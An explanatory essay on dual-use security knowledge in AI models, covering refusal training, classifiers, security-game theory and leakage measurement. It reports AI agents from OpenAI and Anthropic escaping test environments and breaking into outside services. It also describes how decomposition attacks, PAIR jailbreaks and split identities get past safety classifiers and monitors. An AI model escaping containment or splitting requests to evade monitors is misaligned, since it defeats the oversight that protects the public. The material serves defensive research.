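# Reasoning About Attackers in Order to Defend: What AI Models Need to Know and What They Should Disclose

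## Why defence and attack draw on the same knowledge

AI models help people defend computer networks, laboratories and public services. This includes reasoning about attacks, because a defender has to know what an attacker could do before deciding what to block, watch or repair. The same reasoning can help an attacker, so developers have to decide how much a model should know about attacks, how much of that knowledge it should disclose, and to whom.

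A hospital technician who finds malicious software (malware) on a ward computer might ask an AI model, "How does this malware stay on the machine after a restart?" Someone who has just bought the same malware and wants it to survive on the hospital's computers might ask the same question. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses a question much like this one as its example of requests that have different intents but the same wording. Malware that survives a restart has usually left an instruction somewhere that makes the computer start it again, and the correct answer to both people is where to find that instruction. The technician needs to know this so she can remove the instruction, because the malware may be back the next morning if she deletes only the running program. The attacker needs the same information to make sure the instruction stays in place.

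Such requests arise well beyond malware. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and who may be planning a holiday display, a school project or a bomb.

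Dual-use information helps people both to carry out a harm and to prevent it. Almost all knowledge does this to some degree, since even a street map can help a burglar, so the term is only useful when the information helps substantially with both. Whether information is dual-use doesn't depend on who asks for it. The technician's honesty doesn't change what is in the answer she gets, and if she posts it on a public forum, the attacker can read it.

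### Adversary models and defensive explanations

Defenders organise what they know about attackers in an adversary model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and is likely to do next. In the hospital's model, the most likely attacker might want a ransom, know some staff names from the website, be able to send email but not enter the server room, and look for the backups once inside the network. Each item suggests a defence, such as keeping one copy of the backups off the network. Security professionals call building such a model "threat modelling". In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI says it works with other leading developers, through a nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum, towards a shared understanding of threat models for AI. It describes threat modelling as a way to find out how someone could weaponise AI capabilities,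 where different attackers meet bottlenecks, and how the most advanced models might give them real help.

An adversary model good enough to defend with is also at least the outline of an attack. How detailed it must be depends on the task. To decide to move the backups, a defender only needs to know that attackers look for them, but to clean an infected computer, the defender needs to know exactly where this malware left its instruction.

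A defensive explanation is a text that a defender gives other people to tell them how to prevent or detect an attack, or repair its damage. Examples include a mitigation plan for a hospital's board and a software company's warning to its customers. These texts are shared more widely than the adversary model behind them, often with readers the writer does not know.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and advisory

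The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Most describe a weakness in an information system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone could exploit or trigger. A help desk that resets passwords for anyone who calls, for example, has a vulnerability in its procedures. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. According to the reference pages of IEEE, the engineers' professional association, harm also requires an attacker who can exploit the flaw and a way to reach it.

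An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. CERT/CC, which coordinates between the people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them, describes how this usually happens. A researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor or a coordinator, an analyst confirms the report and ranks it against others, and the vendor prepares a remedy, ideally a patch.

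Someone must then tell users about the flaw. A security advisory is a notice, usually from the vendor, that a product has a flaw and that its users should take certain steps. CERT/CC says there is no single right way to release this information. It may appear in a blog post by whoever found the flaw, on a mailing list or in CERT/CC's own published notes.

Suppose that one maker's side doors fail to latch in cold weather. In software terms, the bad latch is the vulnerability, a method for getting through the door in the cold is the exploit, the new latch is the patch, and the maker's letter to building owners is the advisory. The maker has to say in the letter which doors are faulty and in what conditions, or the owners cannot check their own. A burglar who gets a copy also learns which doors to try, and he can keep trying them until the owners have fitted the new latch.

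*Explaining Security Lingo*, by the software company Red Hat, defines the vulnerability window as the time from publication of a flaw until a fix or workaround is available or, if the vendor publishes the flaw and the fix together, until users have installed the fix. Publishing a flaw without any remedy is the worst case for defenders, and CERT/CC warns that it can give attackers the advantage for as long as the window lasts. Keeping a flaw secret also carries risk, because people who don't know about it cannot protect themselves from someone who found it independently.

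### Where a developer can restrict a model

A developer who wants a model to help the technician and not the attacker can adjust four things: the model's training data, its training to refuse, the safety classifiers around it, and who may use it.

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and it picks up knowledge of attacks from that text. Developers can remove documents about attacks before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls this data curation and gives virology papers as an example of material that might make a model more useful for harmful biology. Curation is the most thorough of the restrictions, because a model that never learned a fact can neither disclose it nor use it to help a defender, unless it works the fact out from other knowledge or looks it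 up. Curation is also hard to do well, since filters make mistakes and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. A related technique, unlearning, trains a finished model to suppress a chosen area of knowledge.

Training a model to refuse changes how it uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. After the first stage of learning, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad responses, including refusals of harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that models traditionally trained this way either comply fully or refuse outright. They consider this a poor fit for dual-use requests, many of which can be answered safely in general terms but not in detail. Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, judging the output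 and not only whether the request looks harmful. According to OpenAI, this training penalises responses that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more severe breaches, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. A refusal that points to a safe alternative can earn some of that reward. Users look for ways around both kinds of training by writing prompts known as jailbreaks.

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. OpenAI also lists other responses to a suspicious exchange, such as sending the request to a less capable model or passing the matter to enforcement, which combines automated and human review. A classifier that examines one message at a time can miss what Linder and colleagues call request segmentation, in which an attacker divides a job into small requests that each look innocent. To catch this,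 the developer has to watch an account over many exchanges, but a defender's account will also contain many questions about attacks.

The remaining choice is who can use the model. A developer may keep it in-house, offer it to everyone with the same limits, or set up verified access, which offers a model that refuses less to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a tiered programme of this kind for customers who work on cyberdefence. In the same document, it argued that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone, because cybersecurity affects almost every field.

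Most of these controls work only if the developer keeps possession of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Users can then leave out the classifier, run the model without anyone's approval, and undo the refusal training with some further training. Gaps in the model's knowledge should be harder to fill, since users must first find the missing material, and Bengio and colleagues count data curation among the promising protections for open-weight models. They also stress that release is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold. The attacker in the hospital example may well be using such a model offline, while the technician is more likely to have a product her employer has approved, with all its restrictions in place.

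### Reasoning traces and final answers

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before they write the final answer for the user. Given the technician's question, a model might use the trace to build an adversary model by going through half a dozen ways malware can restart itself, comparing each with the log she supplied, and working out what the attacker probably did next. The final answer might be a three-line defensive explanation that tells her which entry to remove, which password to change, and which two other computers to check for the same entry.

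The developer can show the user the model's reasoning trace, hide it, or show a summary. Data curation affects both the trace and the final answer, but a classifier that reads only final answers does not restrict the trace. A trace hidden from the user can still be accessible to others. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring these traces for signs of harmful plans among the safeguards open to developers, and anyone who can read the traces or steal the records gets the information about the attack along with the defence.

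### The two errors

A model can mishandle a dual-use request by helping an attacker or by failing a defender. Campbell and colleagues treat successful jailbreaks and refused defenders as opposite failures of one trade-off. They study defensive refusal, in which a model refuses a legitimate request for help with defence, but a model also fails a defender if its answer is vague, or wrong because its training data lacked the relevant knowledge. A model can easily avoid one error if it ignores the other. It would be safe if it refused everything, as OpenAI remarks, and it would never refuse a defender if it answered everything.

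A little arithmetic shows why the two errors are hard to reduce together. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a particular sentence are attackers. Let *H* be the extra harm that an attacker does with the answer, over what he could have done without it, and *L* the loss to a defender who does not get it. If the model sees only the sentence and refuses it a fraction *r* of the time, the average cost per request is

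*p*(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*rL*.

Raising *r* lowers the first term and raises the second. Because the expression is linear in *r*, the best policy is to refuse every time if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, and never if it is smaller. With one attacker among a thousand senders, refusal is the better policy only if *H* is more than 999 times *L*. That may be true for some questions about pathogens and false for most questions about malware, but the quantities are hard to estimate. Linder and colleagues point out that a few capable attackers cause much of the harm from cyberattacks, whereas the benefit to defenders adds up across many ordinary users. An average value of *H* can therefore depend almost entirely on rare events.

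To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs something besides the sentence. The developer could verify who the sender is, as in verified access, or control how much detail the answer contains, as in safe-completion. Knowing the sender is not enough, because an attacker can also use an answer that the model wrote for an honest defender, as the burglar used the letter about the doors.

The first question is what reasoning about attacks a model needs in order to defend against them. The second is how much its outputs reveal. This is measured by leakage, the amount by which an output raises a reader's ability to work out the harmful information behind it. The third is whether a developer can separate reasoning from disclosure, so that a model reasons about the attack in full and discloses only what the defence requires.

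### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work, such as the small calculation above, shows what follows from stated assumptions. It can prove that a certain kind of rule cannot avoid both errors. Observation is needed to determine whether real attackers and defenders fit the assumptions.

Controlled experiments can identify causes. If researchers send a model two sets of requests that differ in only one respect, and it refuses one set more often, they have good reason to think that difference is the cause. Applying the result to real use is harder. Bengio and colleagues note that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack, that a model trained on the test questions will score too high, and that poor testing can miss real abilities. In biology, laws, treaties and the danger of publishing the results push researchers towards harmless substitutes, such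 as growing low-risk bacteria. An experiment also describes only the models tested, which newer ones soon replace.

Reports from deployed systems, such as those on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, record what happened outside the laboratory. They can establish that something occurs, but seldom how often or what caused it. For example, a rise in recorded attacks may come from attackers' use of AI or from better detection. Companies also write many of these reports about their own products or breaches, and they choose what to publish.

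Case reports follow a single disclosure or decision closely enough to show how an arrangement worked and where it failed, but they don't show how often such arrangements work or fail. If no attack followed the publication of a flaw, a reader cannot tell from the case alone whether the precautions worked or nobody tried to exploit the flaw.

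## Theory: what a defender loses without a model of the attacker

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, offers a simple setting for measuring how much a model of the attacker helps a defender. In a security game, a defender has too few guards for the places she must protect, and an attacker chooses one place to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes each target with four numbers: the defender's and the attacker's results from an attack when a guard is there, and their results when no guard is there. In this model, a guard at the attacked target always improves the defender's result and worsens the attacker's.

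Most of this work uses the Stackelberg form of the game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker sees it before he chooses. Her plan is usually random, so he sees only the odds. He might watch an airport for weeks and learn that the dogs patrol one terminal on three days in four, but he has to plan without knowing where they will be on the day of his attack. Being watched can even help the defender. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), she can build a reputation for certain odds to steer him towards a choice that suits her better. Police at Los Angeles airport have used a program built on such games to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used another to assign armed marshals to flights.

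### One guard and two sites

Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites. She loses 10 if the attacker strikes the first site while it is unguarded, 4 if he strikes the second while it is unguarded, and nothing if he strikes the guarded site. He knows how likely each site is to be guarded and wants to do as much damage as he can.

If the guard spends half the time at each site, the attacker goes to the first and finds it unguarded half the time, so the defender loses 5 on average. If the guard is always at the first site, the attacker goes to the second, and she loses 4. To do better, she has to divide the guard's time between the sites in the right proportion. Let *p* be the chance that the guard is at the first site. Her expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack there and 4*p* from an attack on the second site. The attacker picks the site where her expected loss is larger, so she does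 best when the two losses are equal. Solving 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p* gives *p* = 10/14 and an expected loss of 40/14, or about 2.86.

| Chance that the guard is at the first site | Expected loss if he attacks the first site | Expected loss if he attacks the second site | Loss after he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10/14 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Without considering the attacker, a defender might split the guard's time evenly because it seems fair, or keep him at the first site because that site is worth more. She can find 10/14 only by working out where the attacker would go for each value of *p*.

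The defender needs very little knowledge of the attacker to make that prediction. She used only her own losses and assumed that he wants the opposite of what she wants, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. The 10/14 plan is also her best plan for the worst case, since she expects to lose 2.86 whichever site he picks. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) reports that some deployed systems are built on the zero-sum assumption, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that real attackers' aims are seldom the exact reverse of the defender's. For example, a target's propaganda value may matter a great deal to the attacker but hardly at all to the defender.

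If the defender knows what the attacker wants, she can get her expected loss below 2.86. Suppose he gains 1 from a successful attack on the first site and 3 from one on the second, where there is something he can sell. He then prefers the second site whenever 3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/4. So she sets *p* just above 1/4, which keeps the guard at the second site almost three-quarters of the time. He still attacks there, and her expected loss falls to about 1. But if she has misjudged him and he only wants to hurt her, he attacks the first site, and her expected loss is about 7.5. In this example, relying on a detailed adversary model lowers her expected loss by 1.86 if the model is right and raises it by 4.64 if it is wrong.

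An attacker may also mislead the defender on purpose. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who learn an attacker's preferences by trying different odds of guarding each site and watching how he responds. In its example, the two sites matter equally to the defender, and an attacker who hides his preference raises her expected loss from 1/4 to 1/2. The paper proves that in security games his best deception is to make her adopt the plan that minimizes her worst-case loss, which she could have worked out without learning anything about him. This result does not hold in every Stackelberg game, as *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out. The defender can counter the deception by departing slightly from the plan she has learned. In the same example, if she slightly reduces how often she guards the site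 he values less, he has to attack that site to keep up the pretence, and he ends up worse off than if he had been honest.

All of these calculations assume a complete list of sites. Suppose the defender has forgotten a back gate, where she would lose 6 in an unguarded attack. The guard never goes there, so if an attacker finds the gate, she loses the full 6, more than under any plan in the table. Had she known about the gate, she could have kept the guard there about a third of the time and reduced her expected loss to 3.87. In software, the forgotten gates are vulnerabilities that the defender has not found, and an attacker may spend most of his effort looking for them.

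### The case for teaching AI agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (February 2026), argues that defenders should have AI agents that find such gates and try to get through them. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) The argument begins with the cost of labour. Experts need a long time to build a sophisticated exploit, so attackers have either concentrated on a few valuable targets or run generic tools against thousands. A small organisation with unusual software was fairly safe because attacking it was not worth the trouble. Agents change this because they can adapt an attack to each system at almost no extra cost, so attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. If an attempt costs one dollar and a break-in earns 5,000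 dollars, the attacker makes money at any success rate above one in 5,000.

Zhuo and colleagues imagine an attacker who is skilled, short of labour and interested in money. They also assume that restrictions on models won't stop him, because he can run an open-weight model and train away its refusals. They think filtering the training data doesn't help much either, because many attacks depend on reasoning about a system rather than remembering a published exploit.

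Their last premise is that today's defensive tools find vulnerabilities but are poor at predicting how an attacker would use them. A hospital might have a list of 400 flaws and enough staff to fix 20 this month. It could use an agent as an adversary model, running it against a copy of the hospital's network to see which flaws it can exploit to reach the patient records.

Most hacking agents so far follow a workflow that people designed, calling scanners and other tools in turn. Zhuo and colleagues would instead train agents inside simulated networks called cyber ranges, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success. Hacking suits this training because an exploit either works or does not. They also want benchmarks that cover a whole attack, including steps that existing tests leave out, such as chaining several exploits.

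As for safeguards, developers would test each version of an agent and use its score to decide where it may run. The most capable versions would stay inside isolated ranges that log everything they do. Developers would then use those logs to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and would release those agents to the public.

#### Does the skill have to be taught?

The best agents scored 55% or less on every attack benchmark that Zhuo and colleagues listed, but those results were soon out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Defenders gained from the same ability. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites figures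 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, showing 423 security fixes in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single release. This is good evidence that a model with attack skills can help defenders, although a count of fixes doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker would have used.

Yet Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This supports the prediction that attackers will get capable agents whatever defenders do. It also weakens the case for a special programme to train hacking agents, since defenders may get what they need from general progress in AI. And it casts doubt on the plan to release agents that can only repair flaws, because an agent that understands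 a flaw well enough to fix it can probably exploit it too.

#### Can developers contain it?

Happe and colleagues expect agents to favour attackers in the short term, because people with little training can now do what used to take years to learn. They think organisations that cannot afford security testing may benefit in the longer term. They also report that someone has already used an open-source agent framework to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of the 113 security systems it covered had offensive or dual-use capabilities, so attackers have many more tools they could adopt.

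In criticising access controls, Zhuo and colleagues point out that restricted models can leak and that other people can rebuild them. The same is true of the agents they propose to train, even though they would not publish the strongest ones. Their best reply is that attackers will develop the skill anyway and defenders need to have it first. A head start only helps if someone repairs the flaws the agents find. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. The reports have since improved, and the maintainers now spend hours a day reading good ones.

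Testing is dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents have also escaped from tests and compromised outside services. Stricter isolation might have contained them, but the whole proposal depends on isolation, which two leading developers failed to provide.

The evidence on training is less direct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models further on code containing security flaws. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, but not when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. It also found that models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave, so developers could avoid the problem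 by stopping training earlier. Neither experiment tested attacking a practice network, which is quite different from writing flawed code for a user.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, considered the opposite design. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes an advanced AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists who studied what people do and avoided discussing what they think. This AI could still understand physical objects and technology extremely well.

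The proposal is meant to avoid dangers from the AI itself. An AI with a good enough model of its programmers could work out how to deceive or manipulate them. If it simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation might be conscious and might suffer, a possibility that Arbital calls "mindcrime". The AI might also model hostile superintelligences far away, and its conclusions about their threats or offers could affect its behaviour. An AI that could not model its own mind well would also find it harder to improve itself.

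Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant later made a broader case for AI that does not model humans. They give the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system. If it has learned what people approve of, it may produce a bad design that looks good to the inspectors. If it knows nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. The same would apply to an AI that writes a hospital's security plan for managers who cannot easily check it.

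Arbital admits that the restriction is "very severe". It would rule out some obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, and even what they mean by a command, while leaving most of the other problems of building a safe genie unsolved. Designers might also need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, or anything that humans had partly affected. On a computer network, people have affected nearly everything, including log files, which record what staff and intruders did. In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

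In the guard example, such an AI could probably find the 10/14 plan, which requires only a crude model of the attacker as someone who goes wherever he can do the most damage. It could also search for the forgotten gate. It would probably have trouble discovering that this attacker prefers the second site, or judging which fraudulent email a tired nurse would open.

Unlike the genie, which could not model any mind in detail, a chatbot that refuses questions about attacks can still model attackers and users. It also keeps its knowledge of attacks but withholds it, whereas the genie might know every published exploit and explain them to anyone who asked, because nothing in its design addresses misuse by users. Removing attack knowledge from a model is a little closer to the genie's restriction, since it limits what the model knows, but the missing knowledge is about attacks and not about minds.

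### How detailed an adversary model must be

A defender who doesn't know exactly what her attacker wants can still draw up a short list of possible attacker types. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, do this to place sensors against multi-stage attacks. They give each type different goals and choose the placement with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much more the defender loses than she would have if she had known the attacker's type.

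The guard example already has two types of attacker, one who wants to do as much damage as possible and one who prefers the second site. For *p* between 1/4 and 10/14, the defender's regret is 10(1 − *p*) − 2.86 against the first type and 4*p* − 1 against the second. Both are about 1.33 when *p* is about 0.58, so she can choose sensible odds without knowing which type she faces or how likely each one is. At those odds, learning the attacker's type would reduce her loss by about 1.33, so she is better off without an investigation that costs more than that.

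*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) offers a general test of whether a defender's model of the attacker is good enough for the decision at hand. She calculates her regret for every set of attacker beliefs and preferences she finds plausible, and the model passes if the largest regret is below a limit she has set. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in a large class of security games, the defender's best plan against an attacker who watches her is also a best reply to one who does not, so she need not find out whether he is watching. This may not hold if the attacker can hit several targets at once.

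Other gaps are more serious. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) explains that the Stackelberg plan can do badly against a stubborn attacker who ignores what he has observed. If the defender has set *p* near 1/4 and he attacks the first site regardless, her expected loss is about 7.5. In long espionage campaigns, according to *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022), the defender knows little about her opponent, while he has studied her systems closely. She may not even be able to quantify her losses.

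Categories work well in these games partly because the defender only has to choose where to send the guard, who always stops the attack if he is in the right place. The hospital technician cannot count on that, because she cannot tell from the category "malware that survives a restart" which place to clean. Game theory does not settle how much of that detail an AI model must learn in advance and how much it could work out from general knowledge of computers.

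## Theory: how much a defensive explanation reveals about the attack

Anyone who reads a defensive explanation can reason backwards from the remedy to the flaw, and they learn more when the advice is specific to that flaw.

Suppose a building has eight doors, and one of them is weak. A security adviser knows which one it is and writes to the owner recommending new locks for *n* doors, always including the weak one. A burglar who knows only that one of the eight is weak gives each door a 1/8 chance of being the weak one. If he then reads the letter and assumes that the adviser picked the other doors at random, he gives each door on her list a 1/*n* chance. He learns exactly which door is weak if she lists only that one, and nothing new if she lists all eight. He can use what he learns in this building until the owner has fitted the locks, and in other buildings of the same design.

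### Measuring leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a formula for how much such a text gives away. If a reader gave the correct answer a probability *a* before reading and *b* afterwards, the leakage is

*b* ln(*b*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The logarithm measures how far the reader's belief has moved, and multiplying by *b* gives more weight to readers who end up confident. Without that factor, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. With it, the first scores 0.02 nats and the second 1.98.

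| Doors on the list | Burglar's belief in the weak door | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The targeted plan is the cheapest, because the owner buys only one lock, but it reveals the most. One extra lock removes two-thirds of the leakage and three remove more than nine-tenths, but the owner needs seven to remove it all. The adviser also has to choose the extra doors carefully, because a burglar who knows that she always adds the doors on either side of the weak one will pick the middle door.

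The formula gives a low score to advice that confirms what a reader already suspected. A rise in confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 leaks only 0.09 nats, although it may be enough to make a cautious burglar act. The formula also ignores how much harm he could do, so advice about the door to a broom cupboard can score the same as advice about the door to a pharmacy.

### Inferential adversaries

Safety tests often check whether an attacker, such as someone using a jailbreak, can make a model produce a forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues call this attacker a security adversary, and he either gets the output or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer and does not need the model to state it. His score is how much everything the model has told him reveals about the answer, so a model can defeat every security adversary and still let an inferential adversary learn the answer.

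Suppose four of the building's doors face north and four face south, four have the cheap latch and four the expensive one, and four open inwards and four outwards, with each combination occurring once. The adviser's one rule is never to name the weak door. A caller asks which side of the building it is on, and she says the north. Another day he asks which latch it has, and later which way it opens, and she answers both times. A caretaker might ask any of these questions. The three answers narrow the caller's options to four doors, then two, then one, and his total leakage goes from 0.17 nats to 0.69 and then to 2.08. The adviser has kept her rule, but the last answer leaked the most, though it seemed as harmless as the first.

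### Testing decomposition attacks

An attacker can automate this kind of questioning with a decomposition attack. He starts with a question that a large model would refuse to answer, and uses a smaller model of his own to split it into several questions that the large model would answer. He asks the large model these questions in separate conversations, and the smaller model combines the answers.

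To test the method, Glukhov and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts did not consider the questions dangerous. The researchers kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled unsafe. The target was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama Guard also checked the target's inputs and outputs, so it would have blocked any of these questions if the attacker had asked them directly. Two much smaller models acted as the attacker. The researchers recorded the probability that each assigned to the correct option before and after the attack.

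They compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt to get a direct answer. Each attack typically took six exchanges with the target.

| Method and attacking model | Leakage, biology (nats) | Leakage, chemistry (nats) | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
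| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Decomposition, Llama-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR, Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

A rise in belief from 0.25 to 0.81 corresponds to about 0.95 nats of leakage, and a rise from 0.25 to 0.38 corresponds to about 0.16. Decomposition had the higher average in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral-7B in chemistry could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). Decomposition also triggered the filters less. With Mistral-7B, it produced about one flag for every three attacks, while PAIR produced one or two per attack. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because it has to get a forbidden question past the filter and also get a clear answer, whereas decomposition can extract some information from every exchange.

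In the conference version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) used 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity, with four target models and three attackers. Decomposition again extracted more on average, even from a model that the researchers had put through unlearning. The unlearning had reduced the model's WMDP score from 66% to 38% (guessing would get 25%). Perhaps the model had lost many of the answers but kept the surrounding knowledge from which an attacker could work them out. The researchers did not have the resources to tune the unlearning, and better tuning might have made the model more resistant.

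In one of their transcripts, a defensive explanation reveals an attack. The attacking model's goal was to answer a question about making a microbe more dangerous. It used PAIR to prompt the target model for a research proposal on making the microbe less dangerous. The target wrote one that passed the filters, and the probability the attacking model assigned to the correct answer rose to 80%. This is a single transcript, so it cannot show how often such leaks happen.

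Decomposition often failed. Sometimes the attacking model left out information the target needed, such as when it asked about a computer program without including the program. Other questions asked for a fact that nobody could work out from other facts, and the attacking model ended up asking for it directly. A defender therefore has more reason to worry about answers that a reader can reach by reasoning than about isolated facts, which a filter can recognise.

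The target models date from 2024, and both attackers and targets have improved since. A more capable attacker would ask better questions but would also have less to learn. The experiment compares the target's help only with no help, so it does not show how much the small models would have gained from a textbook or a search engine. Choosing among four options is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure.

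Later work supports part of the explanation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) used a newer target, GPT-4.1, and found that when a target would answer a question directly, splitting the question made the results worse. The attack's benefit therefore came from the stronger model's knowledge, and splitting was only a way to get it.

### Putting a limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also ask what a developer must do to guarantee that expected leakage stays below a limit, ε (epsilon), for the worst combination of question and adversary. Their example of a mechanism that meets the limit is randomised response, which they adapted from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The user gets the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise gets a safe reply, such as a blank. The developer finds the largest leakage that any single answer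 could cause and sets *t* to ε divided by that number, capped at 1.

Suppose the worst answer would raise an attacker's belief from 0.25 to 0.70. That answer leaks 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.25), or about 0.72 nats. If the limit is 0.1 nats, *t* is 0.1/0.72, so the model may answer about 14% of the time. If a blank reply is worth nothing to honest users, they get only about 14% of the value they would get if the model always answered.

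This tradeoff is much worse than the one in the survey method. A researcher who surveys thousands of people wants an average, which she can correct because she knows how much noise there is. The hospital technician wants one particular answer and has an 86% chance of getting a blank.

An attacker can also repeat a question. If the mechanism makes a fresh random choice each time, ten attempts give a 78% chance of getting the answer at least once. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each of *k* answers leaks at most ε, the total leakage is at most *k*ε plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the same underlying fact determines all the answers. To keep the total leakage for six questions at 0.1, the developer could allow each question a sixth of that, and the model would then answer about 2% of the time.

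The total limits the average leakage, so it can mislead a developer who cares about one true answer. In the building, the first answer leaked 0.17 nats about the weak door and all three together leaked 2.08, four times what adding up three such answers would suggest. The proof still holds because it averages over every answer the caller might have received, given his initial beliefs. If the problem had been on the south side, he would have ruled out the north door and the leakage about it would have been zero. On average, one answer leaks 0.087 nats and three leak 0.26, exactly three times as much. But the adviser knows that the north door is the weak one, and for that door the leakage grows much faster than the average. To protect it, she would have to set her limit for a caller who already has the other two answers.

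A developer who remembers earlier questions can do better. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor can block an attacker if it correctly groups all the requests in his task, because it can then add up what the answers have revealed. In the building example, the monitor would refuse the third question. But the caller can ask each question under a different name. If honest caretakers also use new names and ask the same questions, the monitor cannot distinguish them from him, so it cannot block him more often without also blocking them more often.

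The guarantee also assumes that blank replies reveal nothing. That is reasonable if the model gives blanks equally often for every question, but then users with harmless questions also lose most of their answers. If the developer uses the mechanism only for dangerous questions, an attacker can learn from the blanks. Someone who asks about each of the eight doors and gets a reassuring answer for seven knows that the remaining door is the vulnerable one.

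### What honest users can still learn

Randomised response is a crude mechanism, and a developer might hope that a better one would help defenders more for the same leakage. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any mechanism that satisfies ε. In words, the information that an honest user can gain from one answer is at most the sum of

- ε;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if she knew the answer to the harmful one; and
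- the information that the answer gives an adversary in favour of permitted conclusions.

The developer has to apply this to the harmful question and adversary that make the total smallest.

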